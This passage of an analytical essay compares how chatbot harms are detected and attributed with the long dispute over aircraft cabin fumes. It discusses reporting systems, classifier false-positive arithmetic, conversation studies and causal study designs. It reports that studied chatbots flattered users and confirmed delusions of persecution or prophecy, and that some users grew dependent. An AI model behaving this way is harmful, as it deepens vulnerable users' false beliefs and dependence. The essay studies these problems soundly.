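| Mostly refused applicants with healthy finances | 638 | 1.70 | 16,425 (one run raised no alarm within 40,000) | 1.98 |
| Everyone refused | 519 | 1.65 | 9,977 | 1.89 |
| Mostly refused applicants with weak finances | 403 | 1.65 | 4,629 | 1.76 |

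The flagged groups had suffered substantially more harm on average than other applicants, even when most reports came from people whom the lender had some reason to refuse. Those mistaken reports triggered the alarm sooner, so a quick alarm did not indicate good evidence. When β was raised from 1.2 to 1.8, the alarm needed 11 to 26 times as many reports.

The experiment also shows how easily the assumption about b can fail. With β at 1.8, a relative risk of 1.2 is guaranteed only if no group over-reports by more than a factor of 1.5. The worst group over-reported by a factor of 2.3 when every refused applicant filed a report, and by 2.7 when mostly weak applicants filed. A faster but less strict test performed poorly in one setting, where the groups it flagged first had an average relative risk of only 1.05. It did much better at slightly higher and lower values of β.

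### Agreeing in advance what reports will trigger

Flagging a group has no effect unless someone has to respond. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) propose a reporting system in which people affected by a particular AI system report their experiences, an administrator combines the reports over time, and certain results lead the administrator to act. They knew of no public system like this in mainstream use for AI.

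Dai and colleagues contrast two American databases to show why the second and third parts matter. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards each complaint about a bank to that bank, which must respond. Academics have found worrying patterns across those complaints, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that followed. VAERS staff look for side effects that people report unusually often after a particular vaccine, and finding one leads to further research. VAERS is better at finding a fault that affects many people, though a bank customer is more likely to get an answer.

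Setting the trigger for an investigation in advance is especially useful when people dispute the cause. Once the reports are in, a company can always argue that they are insufficient, and its critics that they are damning. Before a new version of a chatbot is released, both might agree that the company will pause the release and interview a random sample of users if the new version's users file more than 1.75 times as many dependence reports as their share of all users would predict. This rule commits the company to investigate without requiring anyone to agree that the chatbot caused the dependence.

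Who runs a reporting system affects what can be done with the reports. A developer can compare them with its release dates and change the product immediately, but it can also ignore the results or keep them private. A hospital that uses an AI product to write up appointments can collect its doctors' complaints and pressure the supplier. An outside charity or regulator is more independent, but it can't change the product and may run out of money. Dai and colleagues cite UberCheats, a browser extension that was praised but no longer exists.

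They also accept that reports will be incomplete and that organised campaigns can flood the system, but argue that researchers can study these problems properly only in a working system.

### What people post without meaning to report

Social media contains millions of unprompted accounts of chatbot use. In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) studied 137,154 posts from December 2022 to November 2025 on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. They used a program to find recurring topics in the posts without listing the topics beforehand. Posts about using ChatGPT for therapy and posts about feeling attached to it both began to rise soon after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024.

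To find out how early someone could have noticed, the researchers then replayed the posts day by day, using a test that allows for repeated checks, and looked for growth of more than 5% over a topic's earlier level. The earliest alert about therapy came on 29 October 2024, six months before OpenAI withdrew the flattering update to GPT-4o.

That date is a best case, because the researchers chose to monitor therapy after they knew it had become important. When they used the topics the program had learned by March 2023, they got no alert, because the early version of the therapy topic didn't match later posts well enough. An analyst in 2024 would also have received an alert about gratitude towards ChatGPT around the same time, and might not have known which of the two deserved attention.

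More posts about therapy also don't mean more harm. About 20% of the posts about therapy but not companionship also described a positive effect on the writer's life, compared with 1.8% of all posts. The number of posts doesn't measure use either, since people write about what seems new or moves them. An OpenAI study found that 1.9% of ChatGPT messages were about companionship or social or emotional issues. Yet when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, at least 406 of 1,332 complaints on the forum (30.5%) involved emotional attachment or support. The forum showed how strongly some people felt, which the usage figure did not, but not how many people felt that way.

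### Reading the conversations themselves

Chatbot companies can look for harm in conversations that nobody complained about, mainly by using classifiers and clustering. A classifier, usually a language model with written instructions, checks each conversation for a harm that researchers have already defined. Clustering groups similar conversations without a predefined harm, so it can reveal uses that nobody thought to look for. In 2024, Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, combined clustering with automatic summaries in a tool called Clio. Researchers using Clio read descriptions of the groups instead of users' private conversations.

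*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used both tools on 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. The team, which included Anthropic staff, looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgement or take over personal decisions. A small model first discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model rated the potential for each problem in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. It also summarised the worrying ones, and the researchers clustered the summaries.

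Severe potential to distort beliefs was the most common of the three severe problems, appearing in about 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). In typical cases, Claude confirmed a user's belief that relatives or intelligence services were persecuting them, or that they were a prophet. Moderate or severe potential for any of the three problems appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software. The researchers also looked for dependence, which they treated as making the other problems more likely. Some users consulted Claude about almost every action, including whether to shower or eat first.

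Many of these users would never have filed a report. In 0.048% of conversations, the researchers found signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief, and most of those users went on believing it. Users also gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm. People who sent a message Claude had written for them and then regretted it were less satisfied, so they might have complained.

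Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. They used rated conversations because Anthropic keeps them longer than others. The share with moderate or severe potential for harm rose, most sharply around June 2025. New Claude models had come out shortly before, but the rise was gradual. Users may have grown more willing to confide in Claude, or different users may have started rating conversations.

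Most episodes in the accounts that Morrin and colleagues analysed also reportedly began between April and September 2025. This timing isn't strong confirmation, because the support group's form opened in August 2025, when recent episodes were fresh in people's minds. The GPT-4o update of that April can't easily explain a rise among Claude users, because it only changed ChatGPT. Wider use of chatbots could have contributed to both patterns.

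### How a 1% error rate swamps a rare harm

A classifier that is nearly always right can still produce mostly false alarms if the harm is rare. Suppose a harm is present in 0.1% of chats. A classifier catches 90% of the harmful chats and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. For a million chats, the results are:

| | Harmful chats | Harmless chats | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 9,990 | 10,890 |
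| Not flagged | 100 | 989,010 | 989,110 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only about 1 in 12 flagged chats is harmful. A company that used the share of flagged chats as the rate of harm would report 1.09%, 11 times the true figure. It would also miss a real improvement, because halving the number of harmful chats would reduce the number of flagged chats by only 4%, from 10,890 to 10,445.

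Analysts can correct the estimate if they know the classifier's error rates:

true rate = (share flagged − false positive rate) ÷ (share of harmful chats caught − false positive rate)

Here that gives (1.089% − 1%) ÷ (90% − 1%), which is the correct 0.1%. But the correction is sensitive to small errors in the assumed false positive rate. If the analysts believed the rate was 1.05% instead of 1%, their estimate would fall to 0.044%.

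Having people read a random sample of the flagged chats is more reliable. In a sample of 1,000, they would find about 83 harmful chats, which would bring the estimate back to about 900 in total. Missed cases are much harder to find, since people would have to read about 10,000 unflagged chats to find one. Human readers also disagree. Pairs of clinicians judging whether the accounts in Morrin and colleagues' study described delusions agreed 71% of the time.

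Sharma and colleagues' classifier must be far more selective than the invented one, because it rated only about 1,140 of 1.5 million conversations as severely distorting. But that rating is so rare that if the classifier gave it wrongly to just 0.05% of conversations, about 750 of the 1,140 would be mistakes. In the researchers' checks, more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. This suggests that gross errors are rare, but a moderate case rated as severe would still count as agreement. The first screening step also discarded about 10% of the relevant conversations, which would make the estimate too low.

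Sharma and colleagues found one kind of classifier mistake by reading the clusters. The classifier was meant to find users who treated Claude as an authority over them, but in the second most common role among the conversations it picked out, the positions were reversed and users had Claude call them "Master". They advise against treating their figures as precise measurements.

### What happened to the person afterwards

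The share of conversations that are distorting doesn't show how many users are affected. Suppose every user has 100 conversations a month and 0.076% of all conversations are severely distorting. About 1 in 14 users will have at least one in a month if those conversations are spread randomly, but only about 1 in 1,300 will if they all belong to people whose every conversation is distorting. Sharma and colleagues couldn't tell which is closer to the truth, because privacy restrictions limited them to single conversations.

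Complete chat histories can show how a false belief develops, but so far only for a few people. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analysed the logs of 19 users, with about 391,000 messages in 4,761 conversations. The median conversation had 14 messages and the average had 82, so a few very long conversations contained many of the messages. Nine of the logs involved novel pseudoscientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel. All 19 people were in the study because something had gone wrong, so their logs can't show how often such problems occur.

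Even a complete log doesn't show what happened after the conversation ended, such as whether someone who stopped using a chatbot recovered, entered hospital or moved to a competitor, or whether someone who asked for help with a message to an ex-partner sent it. Sharma and colleagues could identify actual harm only when a user mentioned it in the same conversation, so they regard their counts of it as probable minimums.

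A chatbot company has a record of what the user read but usually no medical examination. Aviation cases usually have medical evidence but no record of the exposure. After the flight to Dublin, a hospital examined both pilots, but nobody had measured what they breathed.

Reports from users and their families can supply some of what the logs lack. The 185 accounts that Morrin and colleagues studied described social isolation in 57% of cases, job loss in 17%, and four deaths by suicide. Relatives and others close to the user described isolation more often than users did, by 54 percentage points, and loss of insight more often, by 38 points. They may have noticed what users could not, or may have written only about the worst cases. The accounts are also incomplete. Only eight mentioned a recovery and 30 mentioned continuing symptoms.

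Automated monitoring misses many problems even where harm is easier to define. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. To learn what happens after a worrying conversation, a company could wait some weeks and then ask the same questions of a random sample of users its classifier flagged and a similar sample of users it didn't. The flagged users might well be worse off, but many may already have been worse off before they used the chatbot.

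## How causation was argued in the cabin air dispute

Reports and conversation logs can reveal a pattern of harm without showing what caused it. In the cabin air dispute, both sides have argued about the cause for decades, relying mostly on a handful of studies of crew members.

The best-known evidence for a link comes from *Aerotoxic Syndrome* (Michaelis, Burdon and Howard, 2017), which surveyed pilots of the BAe 146, a British jet with a history of oil fumes, and separately examined 15 incidents. Astrid Heutelbeck, a German doctor, described patients examined after fume events in the proceedings of the *2017 International Aircraft Cabin Air Conference*. An earlier clinical audit by the psychologist Sarah Mackenzie Ross covered 27 pilots. On the other side, Schindler and colleagues tested crew members' urine in 2013 for traces of tricresyl phosphate (TCP), an additive that makes up about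 3% of most engine oils and damages nerves at high doses. *Medical consequences after a fume event in commercial airline crews* (Klerlein and Dubiez, 2025) compared illness in crews with and without a fume event.

| Study | People studied | Comparison group | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michaelis and colleagues, survey | 274 BAe 146 pilots, 14% of those known | Mentions "controls" but does not describe them | 63% reported health effects; 13% had died or permanently lost their fitness to fly |
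| Michaelis and colleagues, incidents | Crews in 15 selected incidents | None | Oil leaks in 13 incidents; lasting illness in eight |
| Mackenzie Ross | 27 pilots referred for psychological assessment | None | Most abilities intact; weaker results for speed, attention and planning |
| Heutelbeck | Patients seen at a German clinic from 2014 to 2017 | Norms for healthy people | Poor gas transfer in the lungs of more than half; fewer small nerve fibres in nearly all |
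| Schindler and colleagues | 332 crew urine samples | People without the exposure | Traces of TCP products in one sample; products of other organophosphates raised |
| Klerlein and Dubiez | 2,577 crew members with a fume event | 12,376 matched crew members without one | Almost the same rate of illness (ratio 1.04) |

### Pilots who came forward

Michaelis and colleagues heard from 274 of roughly 1,960 known BAe 146 pilots. Of these, 36 (13%) had died or become permanently unfit to fly. If none of the other pilots had, the rate among all known pilots would be less than 2%. The real rate is probably somewhere in between, but even an exact one would mean little without the rate for similar pilots on other aircraft, since pilots lose their medical certificates for many reasons.

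The choice of denominator also affects how common symptoms look. The survey found 58 pilots with lasting problems with memory, concentration or similar abilities. The paper gives this as 41%, which is their share of the 142 pilots who described specific symptoms. They made up 21% of everyone who answered the survey.

In a letter to the journal, the Aerospace Medical Association (2017) and four other aviation medicine bodies objected that they could not rule out bias in who answered or in how Michaelis asked the questions. The paper did not include the questions. The five bodies accepted that a group of people had significant, continuing symptoms and attributed them to cabin air, but said little more could be concluded.

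The 15 incidents have a similar problem. Michaelis and colleagues chose them partly because the reported symptoms resembled those of overbreathing or lack of oxygen, so we would expect most of them to include symptoms, and 14 did. The oil leaks found in 13 of them are better evidence, because a pilot who feels ill in the air can't know what mechanics will find later. But the researchers also wanted incidents with extensive records, which may favour those with a confirmed leak. In the conference proceedings, Arie Adriaensen collected 55 official investigation reports from 1996 to 2017, and in 27 of them investigators identified oil or another aircraft fluid. That is about half, a smaller share than 13 of 15, but it still means that many crews who reported fumes were right about the air.

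Mackenzie Ross studied 27 pilots, some of whom described alarming mistakes at work, such as forgetting or confusing numbers from air traffic control. Twelve examiners tested the pilots, with instructions to look for explanations other than fumes. The pilots did well on most tests but worse than expected on some. Mackenzie Ross declined to draw firm conclusions about a causal link because she had no control group and the pilots came from a group that already believed contaminated air had harmed them. The Norwegian newspaper Dagbladet nevertheless wrote that her report added weight to the idea that fumes had caused irreparable nerve damage.

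Heutelbeck's patients provide the best evidence that some of these people are physically ill. More than half of the patients' gas-transfer results fell below the clinic's cut-off, compared with about 5% in healthy people. Expecting to be harmed would not easily reduce the number of nerve fibres in someone's skin, but diabetes, alcoholism and some infections can. The patients were also at the clinic because they had symptoms. To connect the damage with fumes, researchers would need to run the same tests on crew members who had never experienced a fume event.

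Groups like these can show that an illness exists, but not how common it is or whether the suspected cause makes it more common.

### What 14,953 crew records can rule out

Klerlein and Dubiez compared exposed crew with matched colleagues instead of relying on volunteers' accounts. Illnesses that could be related to fumes occurred at a rate of 1,552 per 100,000 person-years in the exposed group and 1,497 in the matched group. Neurological illness affected 2.9% of both groups. The largest excess in the exposed group was in irritation, at 5.1% against 4.5%, a difference that chance could explain.

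The study's results don't quite support its conclusion that fume events clearly have no significant clinical consequences for crews. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.86 to 1.25, so the data are compatible with anything from 14% less illness to 25% more. The upper limit would mean about 370 extra illnesses a year for every 100,000 exposed crew members. A large average effect is unlikely, but the study could have missed a small one, or a severe illness in a few susceptible people.

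Recorded fume events are also an imperfect measure of exposure to oil. If breathing oil raised the rate of illness by half, but only a quarter of the 2,577 people had breathed it, illness in the whole group would rise by only 12.5%, well within the interval.

If seals leak a little oil on ordinary flights, as Burdon and colleagues believe, crew members with and without a fume event would all have breathed it for years, and comparing the two groups could not reveal the damage. A comparison with crews who had flown only the Boeing 787, which doesn't use bleed air, would be more informative. But Burdon and colleagues also argue that years of low exposure make crews vulnerable to a single larger one. If that commonly led to lasting illness, the crew members with a fume event should have been noticeably sicker than their colleagues, and they weren't.

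### One additive in a mixture of hundreds

Schindler and colleagues tested 332 urine samples for TCP products. According to Burdon and colleagues, one sample contained very low levels, though people often summarise the study as finding none. The result is still good evidence that a typical reported fume event doesn't give crews a large dose of TCP.

It is weaker evidence about oil leaks, because many reported smells don't come from oil. If only 5% of the events were confirmed bleed-air incidents, as in British reports, about 17 of the 332 samples would have come from such an incident. The timing matters too. Burdon and colleagues recommend taking urine samples as soon as possible, because organophosphates, the chemical family that includes TCP, probably return to normal levels within two or three days.

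The choice of chemical has been another source of error. TCP has several isomers, which are forms with the same atoms in different arrangements. Toxicologists have concentrated on one, tri-ortho-cresyl phosphate (ToCP). According to Burdon and colleagues, engine oil contains about 600,000 times as much of a related isomer that is ten times as toxic. A safety assessment based on ToCP alone would therefore miss nearly all the danger from this group of isomers. This objection does not invalidate the urine study, because Schindler and colleagues also looked for products of the meta and para forms, which make up most of the TCP in oil.

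A test for any form of TCP still misses most of what heated oil gives off. Researchers have identified more than 100 volatile compounds, as well as carbon monoxide and ultrafine particles. Burdon and colleagues argue that substances that are harmless separately can be toxic together. That is possible, but it doesn't show that this mixture is toxic at the concentrations found in a cabin. A chatbot company that tests only for messages that encourage self-harm could be making a similar mistake to testing only for TCP.

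Finding a chemical in someone's body doesn't establish that cabin air made them ill either. The crew members had higher levels of products from two other organophosphates than the general population, but these could have come from hydraulic fluid or from flame retardants in the cabin. In another study that Burdon and colleagues cite, six of 12 airline passengers tested positive for ToCP exposure, and none had toxic symptoms.

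### Missing doses

The Aerospace Medical Association's letter says that several major studies found no toxic substances at levels approaching clinical significance, and suggests looking for causes other than toxins. This inference is reasonable for ordinary flights but much less secure for fume events, which researchers have rarely measured. *Investigating biomarkers of exposure to jet aircraft oil fumes using mass spectrometry*, a 2025 study, says that measurements of what people inhale on board are still lacking.

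People who believe in the link sometimes fill the same gap with assumed exposures. Burdon and colleagues estimated that a crew member inhales between 0.06 and 339 milligrams of TCP over a 20,000-hour career. They reached the highest figure by assuming that someone breathes the highest concentration from one study for an entire working life. Because the estimates span a more than 5,000-fold range, they can't establish whether the dose is dangerous or safe.

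Ramsden (2025), in *Aerotoxic Syndrome*, suggests that up to half the population might be susceptible to poisoning by known cabin contaminants. Ramsden also infers from a Dutch passenger survey that up to half of flights may cause some malaise. But passengers can also feel unwell because of dry air, lack of sleep or sitting for a long time. The estimate is also hard to reconcile with Burdon and colleagues' observation that few passengers suffer more than irritation after a fume event.

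Laboratory work has made harm from low doses more plausible. Michaelis and colleagues cite an experiment in which exposing nerve cells to very low doses of an organophosphate made them more easily damaged by a later, larger dose. This could explain why crews report more illness than passengers. But the experiment used pesticides on cells in a dish, not oil fumes on people.

*A New Chemical Study Puts Aircraft “Fume Events” Back in the Spotlight* (de Vries, 2026) describes a newer study in the journal *iScience* that screened dozens of organophosphates and found that many can disrupt hormone systems. The researchers named aviation lubricants as one source of exposure to these chemicals. De Vries points out that the screen did not measure what anyone inhales or prove harm at realistic doses. Hormone disruption is also a different harm from the memory and nerve problems at the centre of the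 dispute, so the study gives researchers another effect to investigate but does not explain those symptoms.

Burdon and colleagues published a medical protocol that could make individual cases more informative. It recommends taking blood within hours or days of a fume event, depending on the test, and again one to three months later. The second sample is needed for comparison because normal enzyme levels vary widely, and a low result after a flight may be normal for one person but a sign of exposure in another. Burdon and colleagues also warn that the doses they expect in a fume event are too small for the standard enzyme tests to detect, so a normal result would not rule out exposure.

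The French medical research institute Inserm is trying to collect the missing data on cabin air and crew health together. Its study, *Fume Events in Air Flights*, began in April 2024 with a planned 1,200 participants and examines cabin air with and without fume events.

### Poison, stress or expectation

Michael Bagshaw, a specialist in aviation medicine, argued in 2013 that the symptoms are too varied to form a syndrome, which requires a consistent set of symptoms. In *Health Effects of Contaminants in Aircraft Cabin Air* (2013), he says that design faults on two early aircraft caused the original oil fume problem, and that manufacturers have since fixed them. But he accepts that oil smells still occur on about 1 in 2,000 flights, or 500 per million, which is far above the FAA's figures.

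Michaelis and colleagues reply that a doctor who sees one patient at a time may miss a pattern visible only across many patients. They compare the illness to multiple sclerosis, which can produce almost any combination of neurological symptoms. Varied symptoms therefore don't prove that fumes are harmless. But a list that includes headaches, fatigue, rashes, depression and cancer will fit many sick crew members whatever made them ill. In the researchers' own table, headache, confusion, tingling and nausea match the known hazards of aircraft fluids, but they also match overbreathing or a lack of oxygen.

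Bagshaw has suggested both as explanations. Michaelis and colleagues object that if stress made crews overbreathe, it would call into question how airlines select them. This objection is weak because even a calm, well-trained pilot may breathe too fast when the cockpit fills with fumes. Their better point is that heart and lung disease can also cause overbreathing, so overbreathing alone doesn't show that stress was responsible.

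In 2013 the UK Committee on Toxicity raised the possibility of a nocebo effect, which differs from stress in a real emergency because it depends on expecting harm. A crew member who has read about brain damage from oil fumes might become ill after noticing a smell like dirty socks, even if the smell didn't come from oil. The committee did not claim to have shown that this happened, and there is no reliable way to diagnose it in one person.

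The rival explanations make different predictions. If oil is the cause, people should become ill after breathing enough of it even when they smell nothing, whereas if expectation is the cause, a harmless smell they mistake for oil should also make them ill. Researchers could test these predictions if aircraft carried sensors and crews recorded what they smelled before learning the readings. Airlines that switch to an oil with less odour could also provide evidence, because crews would breathe some oil without noticing it.

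Crews have breathed more cabin air than passengers, as the poisoning theory requires, but they have also heard more about its supposed dangers, so comparing the two groups does not separate the explanations. Studying new recruits would be more useful. If years of exposure create the vulnerability, recruits should rarely become seriously ill after their first fume event, however much they have heard about the supposed dangers.

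Both sides have drawn conclusions too quickly. Low measured concentrations don't establish a nocebo effect, particularly when nobody took measurements during the event. Michaelis and colleagues cite nerve damage and other diagnoses as evidence against a nocebo effect. Physical damage does make expectation an unlikely explanation for a patient who has it, but it doesn't show that fumes were the cause, and it isn't evidence about patients whose tests were normal.

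The crew comparison by Klerlein and Dubiez fits poorly with both theories. The exposed group should have been sicker if fumes often caused lasting illness, whether by poisoning people or by making those who noticed them expect to get sick. The study is weaker evidence about symptoms that pass within hours or days, since people may never see a doctor about them.

### Bradford Hill's nine viewpoints

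The British statistician Austin Bradford Hill helped to show that smoking causes lung cancer. In *The Environment and Disease* (1965), he listed nine things to consider before deciding that an association is causal. People now call them "criteria", although *Causality and the Interpretation of Epidemiologic Evidence* points out that Hill did not intend them as such. He warned that none of them could provide "indisputable evidence for or against" a cause.

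David Gee, who studies early warnings of environmental harm, applied the nine to aircrew illness in the conference proceedings. Burdon and colleagues, including Gee, later reprinted his entries. The last column of this table compares those entries with the evidence now available.

| Viewpoint | Gee's case for a link | How far the evidence goes |
|---|---|---|
| Strength: is illness much more common with exposure? | Health effects in significant proportions of exposed groups | Not met. A proportion needs a comparison, and the largest one found little difference |
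| Consistency: do different studies agree? | Effects fit those of organophosphates, across aircraft types and countries | Partly met. Reports are similar, but many come from volunteers or patients |
| Specificity: does the exposure lead to a particular illness? | A syndrome with common nerve and breathing symptoms | Not met. The symptoms have many other causes |
| Temporality: does exposure come first? | No reports before bleed air; contamination precedes illness | Met for some immediate symptoms; uncertain for lasting illness |
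| Biological gradient: does more exposure cause more illness? | Often, but low doses also have effects | Depends on missing exposure data |
| Plausibility: is there a believable mechanism? | Known effects of organophosphates and other contaminants | Met at high doses; depends on missing data at cabin doses |
| Coherence: does the claim fit other knowledge? | Animal and human data support it | Depends on whether crews receive comparable doses |
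| Experiment: does removing the exposure help? | Some effects fade after exposure stops | Partly met. People also recover for other reasons |
| Analogy: do similar exposures cause similar harm? | Pesticides, welding fumes, leaded petrol and others | Met, but easy to meet |

The lack of dose measurements affects a third of the list. It matters most for the biological gradient, where Gee's entry counts stronger effects at high doses as support but also allows for effects at low ones. The effects of some poisons don't rise steadily with dose, but without measurements, almost any pattern of illness would fit that entry.

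Gee concluded that the evidence was "fair" and that a link was more likely than not. He called his review quick and tentative and said the subject was completely new to him. He asked for a systematic review and a high-quality case-control study, which would compare the past exposures of ill and healthy people. His assessment came eight years before Klerlein and Dubiez published their results.

Other experts reached very different conclusions using the same list. Michaelis and colleagues judged that the evidence met eight of the nine viewpoints, all except the biological gradient. The Aerospace Medical Association replied that it met few of them. Verbeek (2012), in *When Work is Related to Disease*, thought only three could be applied to an actual study and found an "absence of evidence of causality" for aerotoxic syndrome. Using the same methods, Verbeek found moderate evidence that shift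 work causes breast cancer.

Readers can disagree in this way because Hill gave no rule for scoring his viewpoints. One reader may treat a group of ill pilots as evidence of a strong association, while another may insist on a comparison with healthy pilots. Gee rightly says that failing to meet a viewpoint doesn't prove that an exposure is safe. For example, there may be a mechanism that nobody has found yet. But if a large comparison finds almost no difference, that should count as evidence against a link.

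### When a pilot stops flying and starts again

Hill's viewpoints concern general causation. Drug safety specialists also need to judge whether a medicine harmed a particular patient, often using a standard scale. The Naranjo scale, which researchers in Canada published in 1981, has ten questions. A total score of 9 or more makes a drug reaction "definite", 5 to 8 "probable", 1 to 4 "possible", and 0 or less "doubtful". In the World Health Organization's system, assessors compare the case with written descriptions and choose a category, from "certain" to "unlikely", without a point score.

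Both systems give weight to what happens when a patient stops taking the drug (dechallenge) and starts again (rechallenge). If a rash fades when the patient stops the tablets and returns when they restart, coincidence is a less likely explanation.

*Prolonged Disability following Re-Exposure after Complete Recovery from Aerotoxic Syndrome* (Creeden, Blonien and colleagues, 2023) describes a pilot whose history resembles such a test. The 42-year-old noticed a smell like dirty socks after switching on an Airbus A320's air conditioning for 60 to 90 seconds. Within half an hour, his supervisor noticed that he was struggling to speak coherently, and hospital staff recorded slurred speech and trembling hands. He felt fully recovered after nine months, and tests of his memory and thinking were normal. Twenty months after the first episode, he went back to flying A320s. On his fourth flight in a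 week, his vision blurred, his heart raced and his hands shook. He noticed no unusual smell on any of the four flights.

The Naranjo scale was not designed for cabin air, but applying it to this pilot shows where two assessors could disagree:

| Question | Assessor who blames oil | Sceptical assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Have earlier reports established this reaction? | 1 | 0 |
| Did symptoms follow the exposure? | 2 | 2 |
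| Did they improve after it stopped? | 1 | 1 |
| Did they return when it resumed? | 2 | 0 |
| Could something else explain them? | 2 (no) | −1 (yes) |
| Did they return with a placebo? | 0 (not tested) | −1 (yes) |
| Did objective evidence confirm them? | 1 | 1 |
| Three questions on toxic levels, changes in dose and earlier reactions | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **9: "definite"** | **2: "possible"** |

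Much of the gap comes from the second episode. The first assessor assumes there was oil in the air, so the pilot's relapse counts as a successful rechallenge, while the sceptic assumes the air was clean, which makes the flight a kind of placebo. Neither knows, because nobody measured the air. The scale makes their assumptions visible, but it can't show which one is correct.

The absence of a smell makes it less likely that an odour set off a nocebo effect. A nocebo effect is still possible, because the pilot knew he was back in the type of aircraft he believed had injured him. He had also woken with double vision and a headache that morning, before the flight. Those symptoms might have come from the three earlier flights, a migraine or some other illness.

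Stopping and resuming work can therefore link symptoms to flying more easily than to oil, because a pilot who stops work also gets away from night shifts, time changes and responsibility for passengers. To test the oil separately, doctors would have to expose the pilot to clean and contaminated air without telling him which was which. Few would do that to someone who might suffer lasting harm. The method also works badly for permanent damage, since symptoms that never fade can't return. A pilot with irreversible nerve damage would lose points for failing to recover, even if fumes had caused it.

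A doctor could ask a lonely chatbot user to stop for a month and then start again, but the result would be just as hard to interpret. The user might feel better because of the extra time with friends, or worse because the chatbot had been a comfort. The company might also have changed the model during the break, so the user would not be returning to the same exposure.

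## Study designs that can test whether AI is the cause

To test whether a chatbot harmed someone, researchers need to estimate how that person would have fared without it. Nobody can observe this, so researchers need a comparison to stand in for it. The weakest designs have no comparison, while the strongest randomly assign who uses the chatbot.

### Thirty-eight patients in Denmark

A case series describes people who had both the suspected exposure and the suspected harm. *Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use* (Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard, 2026) reports a case series compiled from the records of a Danish psychiatric service. According to *AI and mental health* (Petrova, 2026), the researchers searched more than ten million notes on nearly 54,000 patients for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and twenty common misspellings suggested by ChatGPT. Staff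 wrote the notes between September 2022 and June 2025.

The search found 181 notes on 126 patients. Two of the researchers read them independently, discussed their disagreements, and concluded that chatbot use had potentially harmful consequences for 38 patients. The most common problem was worsening delusions, in 11 patients. Six had suicidal thoughts that a chatbot seemed to worsen, or had asked it about ways to injure themselves. Five used one to count calories obsessively, which aggravated their eating disorders. The notes also described 32 patients who used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, such as learning about their symptoms or easing loneliness.

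The study shows that psychiatric staff are seeing patients whose illness got worse while they were using a chatbot, and it suggests how that might happen. It doesn't show how common this is. The 38 patients are 0.07% of those screened, which may be too low because staff did not routinely ask about chatbots. They are also 30% of the patients whose notes mentioned a chatbot, but that figure may be too high because staff have more reason to write about chatbot use when it seems to matter to the illness.

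The study also does not show that the chatbots were responsible, and in Aarhus University's press release *New research*, the researchers emphasise that it "does not document a direct causal relationship". A person who is becoming paranoid may talk about it to anyone who will listen, including a chatbot, and might have got worse anyway. Østergaard also attributes part of the rise in such notes to greater awareness among staff. He still thinks the evidence is strong enough to advise caution for people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder.

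The OECD's incident monitor omits these caveats. According to the AI-generated summary in its entry *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients*, a study of 54,000 patients found that chatbots "can worsen symptoms". The software classified the entry as an incident on the grounds that chatbot use had "directly led to" suicides and worsening illness. The OECD warns readers not to treat the monitor's content as its official view, but anyone who counts the monitor's incidents will count this one as established harm. If the monitor graded the causal link separately, the software could have recorded what the researchers reported.

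Hospitals could learn much more from the same kind of records if staff asked every patient about chatbot use, whether or not anything had gone wrong. Researchers could then check whether patients with delusions got worse more often if they used chatbots. *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review on patients' use of chatbots, points out that without such a comparison, case reports can suggest how a chatbot might reinforce a delusion but can't establish that it does.

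### Why lonely people may use more chatbots

Surveys allow a comparison because they include people who were not harmed and people who did not use the product. Gallup asked more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries about friendship and AI for a study published in November 2026. Gault (2026) reports in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* that 33% had used AI as a companion and that these people were lonelier. Gallup's researchers said they could not tell whether loneliness led people to use AI companions, using them affected people's social lives, or something else explained both.

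Loneliness could easily produce this result by itself. Suppose 300 of 1,000 young people are lonely, half of the lonely ones use an AI companion, and only a quarter of the others do:

| | Lonely | Not lonely | Share who are lonely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use a companion | 150 | 175 | 46% |
| Don't use one | 150 | 525 | 22% |

A survey could make a helpful AI companion look harmful. Suppose a companion's users are twice as likely as other people to be lonely, although the companion has had no effect on anyone. If it had instead stopped 30 of the 150 lonely users from being lonely, 37% of users would still be lonely, compared with 22% of everyone else.

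Researchers can compare users with non-users who have similar families, incomes and friendships, but they can only adjust for differences they measured. The way they measure use can also create a correlation with harm. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, which covers 119 articles, reports that "problematic use" is associated with symptoms of poor mental health. But the signs of problematic use include emotional dependency and withdrawal, so a questionnaire about it may partly measure distress.

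Surveying the same people repeatedly helps to show whether AI use or the harm came first. The Star's *Lonely?* (2026) describes a study that followed more than 2,000 people in English-speaking countries for 12 months and also recorded major life events. If people become lonelier after they start using a chatbot, that increase in loneliness can't have caused them to start. But someone might turn to a chatbot because a relationship is failing, then become lonelier when the relationship ends. Recording life events reduces this problem if researchers ask about the right ones. The claim in The Star's headline, that talking to a chatbot will make readers lonelier, is more certain than this kind of study allows.

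Surveys that follow people over time also lose participants. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI but heard from only 439 of them (37%) about a year later. The study would understate the harm if the people who became most isolated stopped answering, and overstate it if people who felt better lost interest in a survey about chatbots. The researchers applied a statistical correction for dropout, but any such correction relies on assumptions about the people who dropped out.

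### Using people as their own controls

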